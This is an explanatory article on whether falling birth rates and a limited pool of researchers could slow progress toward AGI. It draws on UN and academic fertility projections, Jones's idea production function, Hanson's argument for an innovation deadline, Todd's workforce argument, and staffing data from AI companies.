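# Could population decline and a shortage of researchers slow progress toward artificial general intelligence?

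## How births, researchers and AI progress are connected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks, which exclude work that needs a body, at least as well as people. Some writers set the bar somewhat higher or lower. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and the work takes people, from researchers who devise training methods to engineers who design chips. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and many economists think a world with fewer people will have fewer new ideas, because ideas come from people. If they are right, low birth rates could delay AGI or even prevent it. Other writers expect a shortage of workers to give firms more reason to automate, or expect AI to do the work of the missing researchers.

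Progress in AI has two main inputs, compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same performance with less compute. If a laboratory learns to train a model as good as last year's with half the compute, it has doubled its algorithmic efficiency and can use the freed compute to train a better model. The two inputs multiply, so a laboratory with twice the chips and twice the efficiency can train as if it had four times the chips.

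Algorithmic progress and compute both depend on people. Algorithmic progress comes directly from researchers, although they need compute to test their ideas. Compute depends more obviously on money and factories, but faster chips also require research. *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*, an *Economist* column on the site of Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, warned that rich countries may have worried too little about needing more and more researchers to keep computing power growing steadily.

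### People, young people and AI researchers

"Fewer people" can mean a smaller world population, fewer young people in one country, or a smaller AI research workforce. One of these can grow while another shrinks. The AI research workforce consists of the people whose work improves the most capable AI systems. It is much smaller than the total staff of AI companies, which includes salespeople and lawyers, and than the number of people who write AI papers, many of whom never work on a leading model.

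The world's population is still growing. According to the UN Population Division, there are more adolescents and young people than ever before, but in the richer regions their number peaked around 1980. A research workforce can grow during such a decline, as it did in the computer chip industry. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) describes how Intel, AMD, Samsung, TSMC and other firms kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the end of the period covered, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The firms managed this increase even though the number of young people in Europe, North America and Japan was falling for most of that time. Samsung and TSMC could also recruit in South Korea and Taiwan, which are outside the UN's group of richer regions, so the example is imperfect. Still, it shows that a shortage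 of children alone is not enough to infer a shortage of specialists.

### Fertility now and the coming peak in population

Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The replacement rate is the fertility rate at which a population keeps its size without migration, about 2.1 in rich countries. The University of Pennsylvania economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that the rate is above 2 because mothers bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, and some girls die before they can become mothers.

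The United Nations' latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, put world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The UN expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in 2013. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28 percent of the world's people. This group includes China, Germany, Japan and Russia, and the UN expects its total population to fall by 14 percent over thirty years. In a larger group that includes India and the United States, growth will probably last beyond 2054.

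A population can keep growing long after fertility drops, which demographers call momentum. Fernández-Villaverde gave Thompson the example of a couple with one child. The couple has not replaced itself, but the child still adds one to the population as long as the grandparents are alive. The population falls once the large older generations die. Momentum accounts for 79 percent of the growth the United Nations expects up to 2054, or around 1.4 billion people.

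Some demographers and economists expect world population to peak much sooner. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) argues that global fertility is probably already below replacement, which no war or pandemic ever caused. According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), the paper's main estimates are a world fertility rate of about 2.2 children per woman or lower in 2026 and a peak population of 9.0 billion in 2056. That peak is about thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN's.

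The two economists fitted a statistical model to fertility data from 236 countries from 1950 onwards, to separate a trend common to all of them from trends specific to each. The common trend peaked in 1978. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fertility is now falling because of the country-specific trends, of which 219 point downward and none is levelling off. The fall has come mostly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, whose larger families used to make up for small ones elsewhere.

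Part of the disagreement with the UN is about current fertility. The usual replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman applies to rich countries. The rate is higher where more young women die or where parents abort female fetuses. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* reports that Fernández-Villaverde puts it nearer 2.2 for the world as a whole, which is only slightly below the world fertility rate of 2.25. The UN's estimates of births may also be too high. Thompson notes that its demographers predicted 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but the country had 230,000. The University of Pennsylvania's *Family of three* says Fernández-Villaverde began to notice in 2019 that the UN was more optimistic about births in Latin America than official statistics warranted.

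The rest of the disagreement is about future fertility. For countries whose populations have already peaked, UN demographers assume that fertility will climb gradually to 1.4 children per woman by 2100. They draw on 39 countries where fertility fell below two and then recovered somewhat. According to Pielke, Fernández-Villaverde told a London audience that such a rebound "does not make a lot of sense". Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick allow only for a small rebound, as women who have put off having children have them later.

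The disagreement is milder than the thirty-year gap suggests. A peak around 2055 matches the UN's own low-fertility scenario, and small differences in fertility add up over half a century. Not all forecasters accept the early date. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (November 2026) summarizes work at a research institute in Austria. In its central scenario, population peaks around 2080, falls by only 2.4 percent by 2100, and then drops more steeply to about 4.2 billion in 2300. The choice between these forecasts matters less for the timing of AGI than one might think, because a newborn takes so long to become a researcher.

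### From a birth to a research career

A child born in 2026 will turn 18 in 2044. If that child goes to university and then takes a doctorate, as many AI researchers do, they will start their first research job at 25 to 30, between 2051 and 2056. Some people skip the doctorate and start at 21 or 22, but a child born in 2026 who did this would still not start until the late 2040s. So nearly everyone who could do AI research before 2045 is already alive. Researchers who start in 2045 at 25 to 30 will have been born between 2015 and 2020.

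Even a large rise or further fall in births from now on can therefore do little to change the supply of researchers over the next two decades. The share of people already alive who learn the work and get to do it can change the supply in that time. That share depends on how many people study mathematics or computer science, move to where the laboratories are, or switch from physics or software engineering, and on how late researchers retire.

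Declines in births that have already happened will affect the number of potential new researchers. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that the number of children in the world has been falling since around 2012. Children born that year will turn 25 in 2037, so if he is right, the worldwide pool of potential new researchers will start to shrink in the late 2030s. The UN Population Division is more optimistic, expecting the number of young people in less developed regions to grow for a few more decades. In some countries, births began to fall much earlier, and the smaller cohorts have already reached the age at which people enter research.

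Anyone who expects AGI by 2035 can therefore almost entirely ignore today's fertility rate. It matters only if AGI still hasn't been developed by the second half of the century.

### The idea production function

To get from a number of researchers to a pace of progress, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the number of researchers and the level of technology already reached. In words: more researchers make technology advance faster, and the more advanced it already is, the harder the next advance becomes. In symbols:

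growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

Jones omits the α, which amounts to choosing units in which α equals 1. The relevant number of researchers is the worldwide total, because any number of people can use an idea at once. Once someone has written the code for a spreadsheet, a million workers can use it, but they need a million computers to do so. Jones therefore warns against applying the equation to one country at a time, since countries such as Singapore and Luxembourg also use ideas from researchers elsewhere.

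**A** is the level of technology. For AI, it can represent algorithmic efficiency, so that A = 1 today and A = 2 when the same performance takes half the compute. **R** is the number of researchers. **α** (alpha) is a constant that fixes the scale. If 1,000 researchers now raise A by 10 percent a year and λ is 1, then α is 0.0001, since 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10.

**λ** (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at once. In a field where 1,000 researchers produce 10 percent growth, doubling their number raises growth to 20 percent if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, growth rises only to about 14 percent, because people duplicate or obstruct each other's work. A low λ also reduces the effect of losing researchers. Halving the field to 500 cuts growth to 5 percent if λ is 1, but only to about 7 percent if λ is 0.5.

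**β** (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they do not get harder to find, and 1,000 researchers will produce 10 percent growth forever. If β is 1, the same 1,000 researchers will produce only 5 percent growth once A has doubled, and it will take 2,000 to restore 10 percent growth. The table gives results for several values of β, with λ at 1 and a starting growth rate of 10 percent. The columns in years assume that the number of researchers stays at 1,000.

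| β | Years to first doubling of A | Years from first to second | Years from second to third | Researchers needed for 10% growth after the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 1,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 23 | 187 | 1,493 | 8,000 |

A constant workforce does not bring progress to a halt in any of these rows. It makes each doubling take longer than the one before, slightly longer when β is small and hopelessly longer when β is 3. For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, and from that condition follows a simple rule:

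steady growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

If λ is 1 and β is 3, a research workforce that grows by 3 percent a year supports technical progress of 1 percent a year. If β is 0.2, the same workforce growth supports progress of 15 percent a year. For any β above zero, a workforce that does not grow cannot support a steady rate of progress, which is why many economists take population seriously as a source of growth.

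Both values of β are based on data. Jones estimates β at about 3 for the United States economy as a whole, where productivity growth stayed level or fell while the number of researchers rose steeply. For chips, β is about 0.2, which can be roughly checked by dividing the growth rate of research effort by that of transistor density. Research effort rose eighteenfold over about fifty years, or roughly 6 percent a year, while transistor density grew by 35 percent a year, and 6 divided by 35 is 0.17. Both estimates assume that λ is 1. They are too far apart for either to be simply applied to AI, and the equation in this form also has no term for compute, which AI researchers need for most of their tests.

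Births affect the equation only through R, the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. A rising share can make up for a falling population. Suppose, unrealistically, that AI laboratories could hire only in the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked. A 16 percent rise in the share of people going into AI research would offset a 14 percent fall in population over thirty years. The number of young adults will fall faster than the total population, though. The United Nations expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 there to shrink by 33 percent by 2054. If that is a fair guide to young people in general, the share would have to rise by half.

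Jones attributes only about 20 percent of American economic growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to longer schooling, better use of talent and a growing share of people in research. None of these improvements can continue forever. Twenty years of education make a person more productive than none, but if the next generation also gets twenty years, schooling adds no further gain. The share of people in research is limited too, and in the model in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022), living standards stagnate in the long run once that share has stopped rising and the population is falling. AI research employs such a small fraction of the world's workers that it could expand many times over before reaching such a limit, although the number of people with the talent to work at the frontier may be much more limited.

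## The case that a falling population would halt innovation before AGI

If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving without limit, although each doubling takes longer than the last. If the number keeps shrinking, technology can improve only up to a limit. Some economists therefore fear that population decline could bring innovation close to a standstill, possibly before anyone has built AGI. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, calls the combination of harder ideas and fewer people the most plausible candidate for a firm limit on progress. If each hour of research yields less and people work fewer research hours in total, it is hard to see where further progress would come from.

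### Why total progress would be finite

Suppose first that ideas do not get harder to find. One generation of researchers has 100 ideas, and each later generation is half the size of the one before. The second generation has 50 ideas, the third 25, and so on. Each generation adds more ideas, but the total never reaches 200.

In 2022 Jones derived the limit for the case in which ideas do get harder to find, using the idea production function. Let the number of researchers start at R0 and shrink at a constant rate η (eta), so that R0 × e^(−ηt) of them remain after t years. With λ at 1, technology then improves at this rate:

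growth rate of A = α × R0 × e^(−ηt) × A^(−β)

Multiplying both sides by A^β and integrating from today, when A equals A0, gives the level of technology in year t:

A^β = A0^β + (β × α × R0 ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

Today's growth rate, g0, is α × R0 × A0^(−β). Dividing the equation by A0^β therefore removes α and R0, which are hard to measure:

(A ÷ A0)^β = 1 + (β × g0 ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) falls towards zero, and technology approaches a ceiling:

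final level of A = A0 × (1 + β × g0 ÷ η)^(1/β)

In Jones's example, productivity grows by 1 percent a year, the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, and β is 3. Then β × g0 ÷ η is 3, and the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59, times today's level. Income per person would never rise more than about 59 percent above what it is today. If growth continued at 1 percent, income would reach that ceiling in 46 years.

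The ceiling depends a good deal on the assumptions. In the table, the rows with a 1 percent population decline and β at 3, 2 and 0 are Jones's own cases. The other two rows apply the same formula, with λ × η replacing η when λ is below 1.

| λ | β | Yearly fall in researchers | Final income, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1% | 2.5 |
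| 1 | 0 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.9 |

The row with λ at 0.5 matters because only the ratio of λ to β can be inferred from steady past growth. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.5 fits such growth as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 3, but it allows more than twice as much further progress because losing researchers matters less when λ is low.

Progress would also fade slowly. Jones says it would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling. Those figures are for a population that shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, the same equations give about 49 to 73 years.

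Jones argues that machines wear out too quickly for a smaller population to benefit from inheriting more of them per person. Machines lose 3 to 5 percent of their value a year, or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year or less. Jones also assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall instead of stagnating.

### Stagnation or endless growth

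Jones uses the name Empty Planet, from a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson, for the outcome in which living standards level off while the population falls towards zero. In the alternative, the Expanding Cosmos, population and income per person both grow forever. Jones told Gilson for *Baby Bust* (2022), an article from Stanford's business school, that there is almost no middle ground between the two. Whether the average number of children settles slightly above or slightly below 2.1 makes little difference to one family, but it eventually determines which outcome the world gets.

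Governments could try to move from one path to the other by paying parents. In Jones's model, people have too few children because they ignore how those children's ideas might benefit everyone else. In the paper's main numerical example, the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year without intervention. With the best policy, the population would grow by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent a year.

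This works only if governments act in time. Once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that another child would add little to it. The best policy would still raise births, but not by enough to keep growth from fading. The case for paying parents also gets weaker as knowledge per person continues to rise. But if productivity growth starts at 1 percent a year, it takes about 240 years to fall that low in the model.

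Jones states in the paper that it is not a forecast, and lists AI among the developments that could keep living standards rising with fewer people. In the interview, Jones said the slowdown is "not right around the corner".

The argument has a gap when applied to AGI, because its ceiling is on productivity across the whole economy. Nobody knows how much general productivity growth AGI requires, or whether the two are closely related at all. A further 59 percent could be far too little or more than enough. Turning the ceiling into a claim about AGI requires a deadline, and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has proposed one.

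### Hanson's deadline

In the Overcoming Bias post *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (August 21, 2023), Hanson argues that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. People try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which makes later ones harder, but greater wealth and better technology make new ones easier to pursue. Since growth has been roughly exponential apart from a few rare jumps, Hanson infers that these effects roughly cancel out. By this reasoning, if the economy shrank to half its peak size, it would produce at most half as many innovations a year.

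Readers objected that innovation would then only slow down, not "grind to a halt" as Hanson had put it. Both descriptions are defensible, because innovation would never quite reach zero, but the total still to come would be finite, like the total number of researchers in the shrinking generations.

Hanson calculated that amount on January 1, 2024, in the Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. The world economy grows at its usual pace for 30 more years, until population peaks, and then shrinks forever. Let D be the time the economy takes to double while it grows, and H the time it takes to halve while it shrinks. If yearly output at the peak is 1, everything the shrinking economy will ever produce adds up to H ÷ ln 2. An economy that kept growing would produce D × (2^(T/D) − 1) ÷ ln 2 in T years. Setting the two equal shows how many years of ordinary growth the whole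 decline is worth:

T = D × log2(1 + H ÷ D)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980 (D). If it halves every 60 years after the peak (H), the innovation still to come after the peak is T = D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D), or about 43 years' worth. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth. Hanson assumes the economy shrinks as fast as the population, so H depends on where world fertility settles.

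| World fertility settles at | Halving time H | Innovation after the peak, in years' worth | Total, including 30 years before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 | 92 |

A "year's worth" means the innovation produced in one year by a world that keeps growing as before. Such a world would produce all 73 years' worth by 2097. In Hanson's scenario, 30 years' worth arrives by 2054, another 28 by 2114, and the last 15 or so over all the centuries after that.

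The date of the peak matters as much as the speed of the decline. Hanson's 30 years to the peak fits the date of 2056 that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect. If the population instead peaks in the mid-2080s, as the United Nations projects, the middle case rises from 73 to about 103 years' worth. The middle case also requires world fertility to fall from about 2.2 to nearly Japan's level, which was 1.4 in the UN figures that Jones uses.

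A bigger problem is that a shrinking population need not mean a shrinking economy. A population that halves in 60 years falls by about 1.2 percent a year, so the economy still grows if output per person rises by 1.5 percent a year. Hanson concedes that the economy might at first shrink more slowly than the population and might peak later, but he thinks the simple model is too optimistic because growth would slow gradually before the peak rather than all at once. Which error is larger depends on how fast productivity growth fades, and Jones's half-lives suggest that this fading could take several decades.

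Hanson's one way to avoid the pause is to build human-level AI that is cheap enough before the decline gets too deep. Machines would then replace the missing people, and the economy and innovation could keep growing. But Hanson expected that doing this in time would be "quite a challenge", and warned that policies to slow AI down would make it harder. A few months earlier, in the post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* (October 13, 2023), Hanson saw only a slight chance of human-level AI arriving before the pause. By default, Hanson expected an economic decline to start in about 40 years and last several centuries.

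In later posts, Hanson worries about culture as well as the number of people. According to the Overcoming Bias list *My Fertility Posts*, he argued in a post on August 18, 2024 that once innovation has slowed greatly, the world may lose the cultures that promote it and take a long time to find them again. In October 2026, he still thought civilizations might keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to make cultures adapt.

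It is less clear whether Hanson still doubts that AI will arrive in time. In a 2026 discussion on Overcoming Bias, a reader asked whether he had changed his mind, since he used to think AGI was decades if not centuries away. Someone who seems to be Hanson replied, "I said nothing about timescales here." His published doubt is therefore almost three years old, and AI has advanced very quickly since. Even if the deadline is right, it is a problem only for people who think AGI needs more than about half a century of ordinary progress.

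### Whether population drives innovation

Both arguments assume that more people cause more innovation. One Overcoming Bias reader argued the reverse, that innovation made population growth possible. This is plausible for most of the past, when better farming let more children survive. If it were the whole explanation, a smaller population would not necessarily slow innovation.

Both explanations can be true, since better tools can feed more people, who can then invent better tools. Only the second link, from population to invention, matters for the future, because the first has weakened or reversed. People now have fewer children as countries get richer. The economies of countries with low birth rates have often grown faster than others, but this does not show how a shrinking world would fare, because those countries can use ideas from abroad.

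Isolated populations are a better test because they could not borrow ideas. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer on Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years, and on nearby Flinders Island, where an even smaller population died out. Rising seas had cut both islands off from the mainland, so their populations were not small simply because they had failed to innovate. But two small groups without writing are a poor guide to a world of several billion people, and Kremer thought such losses of knowledge probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

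Another reader offered the Black Death as a counterexample. Europe lost about half its population, and the Renaissance followed. This is a fair objection to the simple rule that half as many people have half as many ideas, but it does not refute Jones's result, which concerns a population that never stops shrinking. After a single fall, the number of researchers is lower but stable, so progress can continue without limit. Europe's population also eventually recovered.

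Evidence from individual industries, such as chips, is better in one respect, because it compares progress with research effort rather than population. But effort may have risen steeply partly because extra researchers add little, not because ideas are getting harder to find. That would imply a low λ and a higher ceiling. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but leaves its size uncertain.

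### What else has driven growth, and how long it can last

Jones divided the growth in American income per person since 1950, about 2 percent a year, into its sources and estimated that population growth explains only about a fifth of it.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| More people in research | 0.7 | Research employment is still growing, but more slowly in rich countries |
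| Longer schooling | 0.5 | Schooling rose by almost a year per decade, then levelled off |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Discrimination against women and Black Americans declined |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Growth is slowing |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 | The share of people with jobs rose from 55 to 62 percent |

"More people in research" means a rising share of the population working in research, since population growth has its own row. Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and two of the numbers are especially uncertain. The 0.3 points for better use of talent come from one study of discrimination, while a different study found that American manufacturers had become worse at allocating resources. The 0.7 points for research are a remainder that depends on Jones's assumptions that the ratio of λ to β is one third and that the labour force grows by 1 percent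 a year.

If all the temporary sources ran out and population kept growing by 1 percent a year, growth would fall from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent. With a shrinking population, even that growth would fade. Some of the sources are already running out. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s had almost 14, but later cohorts have not had much more. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent.

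The share of people in research could keep rising for much longer. When Jones wrote, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people were researchers, or one or two in every thousand. Jones can easily imagine their number becoming three or even seven times as large as China, India and other countries develop. Even in rich countries, many people with the talent to invent never get the chance. Women made up less than 3 percent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. Children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, and girls and children from poor neighbourhoods are less exposed to them, even when they do as well in mathematics as their peers.

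How long this reserve would last depends on how fast research employment grows. In the OECD, China and Russia combined, it grew by 3 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, the share of people in research would have to rise by about 4 percent a year to maintain that growth. The reserve would then last 27 years if the share could triple, and 49 years if it could rise sevenfold. If the number of researchers only had to stay constant, a sevenfold rise in their share would offset almost two centuries of population decline.

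Economists call these level effects, because each raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. Samuel Kortum, a Yale economist who discussed Jones's paper at the Hoover Institution in June 2022, accepted that sustained growth probably needs a growing population. But he pointed out that level effects push the problem further into the future, and that the world makes little use of the ingenuity it already has. Jones can set such delays aside in a debate about the very long run, but a delay of fifty years may be long enough to develop AGI.

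Hanson is less hopeful about getting more innovation from the existing population. He argues that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally, without much success. That is a reason to doubt that a new policy will suddenly double researchers' output, but a weaker reason to doubt that more Indian or Chinese students will become researchers, since that follows from ordinary economic development.

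### Whether AI has to follow the world economy

Hanson's rule that innovation rises and falls with the world economy describes an average over all industries. Even if the rule holds, innovation in one industry can speed up while the rest slow down if a growing share of the world's researchers and money goes to that industry. Research effort on computer chips, for example, grew much faster than population or the economy for half a century.

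Fields also differ in how quickly they run out of ideas. Jones and his co-authors estimate β at about 0.2 for chips but 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. When β is small, the ceiling on progress can be very high. Suppose the number of chip researchers began to shrink by 1 percent a year while transistor density was still growing by 35 percent a year. Then β × g0 ÷ η is 7, and the ceiling is 8 to the fifth power, or about 33,000 times the starting level, which is 15 more doublings. The first doubling would take little more than the usual two years, but ten would take about 56 years instead of 20, because the decline would mostly slow the later ones.

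This shows that the 59 percent in Jones's example comes largely from a high β and slow initial growth, but it is not a forecast for chips, which may run into physical limits first. A field that improves quickly and whose ideas get harder to find only slowly can advance very far before a shrinking workforce stops it. If AI research is such a field, the general ceiling is of little use for predicting when it will reach AGI.

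The best reply is that AI depends on the rest of the economy. AI developers need chips and power stations, and chip makers need specialized machines and chemicals from many other firms. Hanson showed that in a model with several inputs, a steady decline in just one can halt innovation if investors fund the others only while doing so earns the usual return. Shrinking markets would also make large fixed costs harder to recover. A chip factory is profitable only if its owner can sell an enormous number of chips, so with fewer customers every year, firms would try to avoid such investments. In November 2023, according to his own summary, Hanson predicted that a declining economy would end new hardware.

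Even excellent AI might not make up for a shortage of people if it falls short of human level. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers do some tasks very quickly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, so growth accelerates only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks.

But the dependence on other industries harms AI progress only once those industries begin to shrink. In Hanson's scenario, the world economy keeps growing at its past rate until about 2054, and AI developers can take a growing share of it throughout. Population decline could therefore stop them only if they had not built AGI by then.

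## The case that AI research will run out of recruits around 2030

Jones and Hanson worry about what happens once the population falls. Benjamin Todd argues that AI research could run short of people decades earlier, while the world's population is still growing, because the leading AI companies have been expanding much faster than any profession can for long. He makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026.

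Each discovery in AI makes the next one harder, so developers need an exponentially growing workforce to keep algorithmic progress steady. The workforce has grown that way so far, but only so many people can do the work. If the workforce has to double every one to three years, it will soon have absorbed most of them. Todd thinks the workforce can easily keep growing at this pace to the end of the decade, and that its growth will probably start to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can do the work of researchers by then. Todd expects progress to slow gradually rather than stop, and growth in compute to slow at about the same time.

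Todd's argument assumes the range of one to three years rather than measuring it. Todd admits that it is hard to say who counts as part of the workforce advancing AI, as opposed to selling it or doing other research.

A shortage of researchers could slow both gains in efficiency and the discovery of new methods. By Todd's figures, research has cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years. In 2024, many people thought that training ever larger models on text was bringing smaller gains. Developers then made rapid progress with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Todd counts one such new source of progress every year or two and a more fundamental advance about once a decade. Todd expects researchers to keep finding both as long as compute and research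 talent keep growing.

### Why the workforce only has to stop growing

The idea production function shows how much a field can lose when its workforce merely levels off. Suppose the workforce has been growing at a rate n and algorithmic efficiency at a steady rate g0. In steady growth, β × g0 equals λ × n. If the number of researchers then stays constant, the equation gives

rate of progress after t years = g0 ÷ (1 + λ × n × t)

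β has dropped out, because the past growth of the workforce already shows how fast ideas were getting harder to find. If the workforce used to double every two years, n is about 0.35. With λ at 1, the pace of progress halves in just under three years and falls to a quarter of its old level in just under nine. If the workforce used to double every year, the pace halves in less than a year and a half.

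This slowdown would not require anyone to leave the field, and it does not depend on birth rates. It would also come far sooner than the slowdown in Jones's model, where a shrinking population takes about half a century or more to get halfway to its ceiling. Because the field has depended on very rapid hiring, the effects would appear soon after that hiring ended.

The calculation probably exaggerates the damage, because it attributes all past algorithmic progress to the growing workforce. Some of that progress must have come from compute, since researchers had far more of it for their experiments each year. A λ of 0.5 would double the time the pace takes to halve, from about three years to about six.

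### How fast the companies have grown

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. A year later it had about 4,500 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report based on two unnamed people and summarized in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people in less than a year, apparently in 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, an item on a news digest site about Anthropic's plans to go public, gives a rough figure of 5,000 for 2026.

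| Company | Date | Staff | Months per doubling since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2021 | 300 | |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | 770 | about 21 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 3,000 | 8 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 | 21 |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (target) | 8,000 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | about 6 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | 5,000 | 7 to 8 |

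OpenAI's growth has been uneven, so a single slow year is weak evidence that it is running out of recruits. Right after its slowest recent year, from March 2025 to March 2026, it planned one of its fastest.

Google DeepMind's growth is harder to track because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023. Todd says that Google DeepMind's staff more than tripled between 2021 and March 2025, but some of that growth came from people who already did AI research at Google. Outside estimates put its staff at about 6,700 in 2025.

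All these counts are rough. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects them from company statements and the press, tries to count full-time permanent staff and leave out part-time contractors who label data. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI, because OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and other support staff, whom Google may employ elsewhere in the company. Some Google employees outside Google DeepMind also work on AI. Market research firms' estimates can be much higher than the press figures. In 2025 they already put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees.

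### How many of the staff do research

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the positions open at leading AI companies in early March 2026, and most were not for researchers.

| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work | 31% | 28% |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |

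Much of the growth in sales was in technical jobs that help customers put AI to use. These made up 17 percent of all openings at OpenAI, more than twice the share for research. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 percent of the total, which implies about 700 openings overall and about 50 in research. If its actual hiring followed the same pattern, only about 250 of the 3,500 people it planned to add in 2026 would be researchers.

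Job openings may be a poor guide to the size of the research workforce. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, and that openings do not show who already works at a company. Companies may also recruit their best researchers by approaching them directly. And the category is narrower than the AI research workforce, which arguably includes OpenAI's chip designers and the engineers Anthropic was seeking to build simulated tasks used to train models through reinforcement learning.

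The pattern may also hold only for companies with a lot to sell. According to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot advertise mostly for people to improve language models or build products on them.

Still, researchers will make up a smaller share of a company that sells AI worldwide than they did when it was a small laboratory. Suppose two thirds of OpenAI's 300 employees did research in 2021 and one third of its 4,500 did in 2026. Research staff would have grown from 200 to 1,500, or seven and a half times, while total staff grew fifteenfold. Research staff would have doubled about every 19 months, compared with about every 14 for total staff.

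Slower growth in research staff weakens Todd's argument for two reasons. The supply of recruits lasts longer if each doubling takes longer. Slower growth also means that AI has kept advancing with less new research labour than the staff counts suggest, so future progress may need less of it too.

### What papers, patents and conferences show

Todd's other evidence is that the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, and it includes all of today's leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on the field, shows much slower growth in AI publications, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or one doubling in about eight years. In 2024 the number rose by only 6.3 percent, a rate at which it would take more than eleven years to double.

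The two figures differ because they cover different publications and periods. Todd relies on a 2022 paper by Mario Krenn and colleagues, who counted papers in a few categories of arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints, or papers not yet accepted by a journal. Machine learning was then growing much faster than older branches of AI. Some of the growth also came from preprints becoming more common. The AI Index covers English-language publications in every branch of AI, including journal articles and books, and its figures run two years later. Krenn's number may well have been right for its time and subject, but it is a poor guide to how fast the field is growing now.

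Growth in AI patents has slowed too. The number granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, doubling every two years and nine months on average, but it grew by only 8.2 percent in 2024. China granted almost three quarters of that year's total, so the count partly reflects how readily China grants patents.

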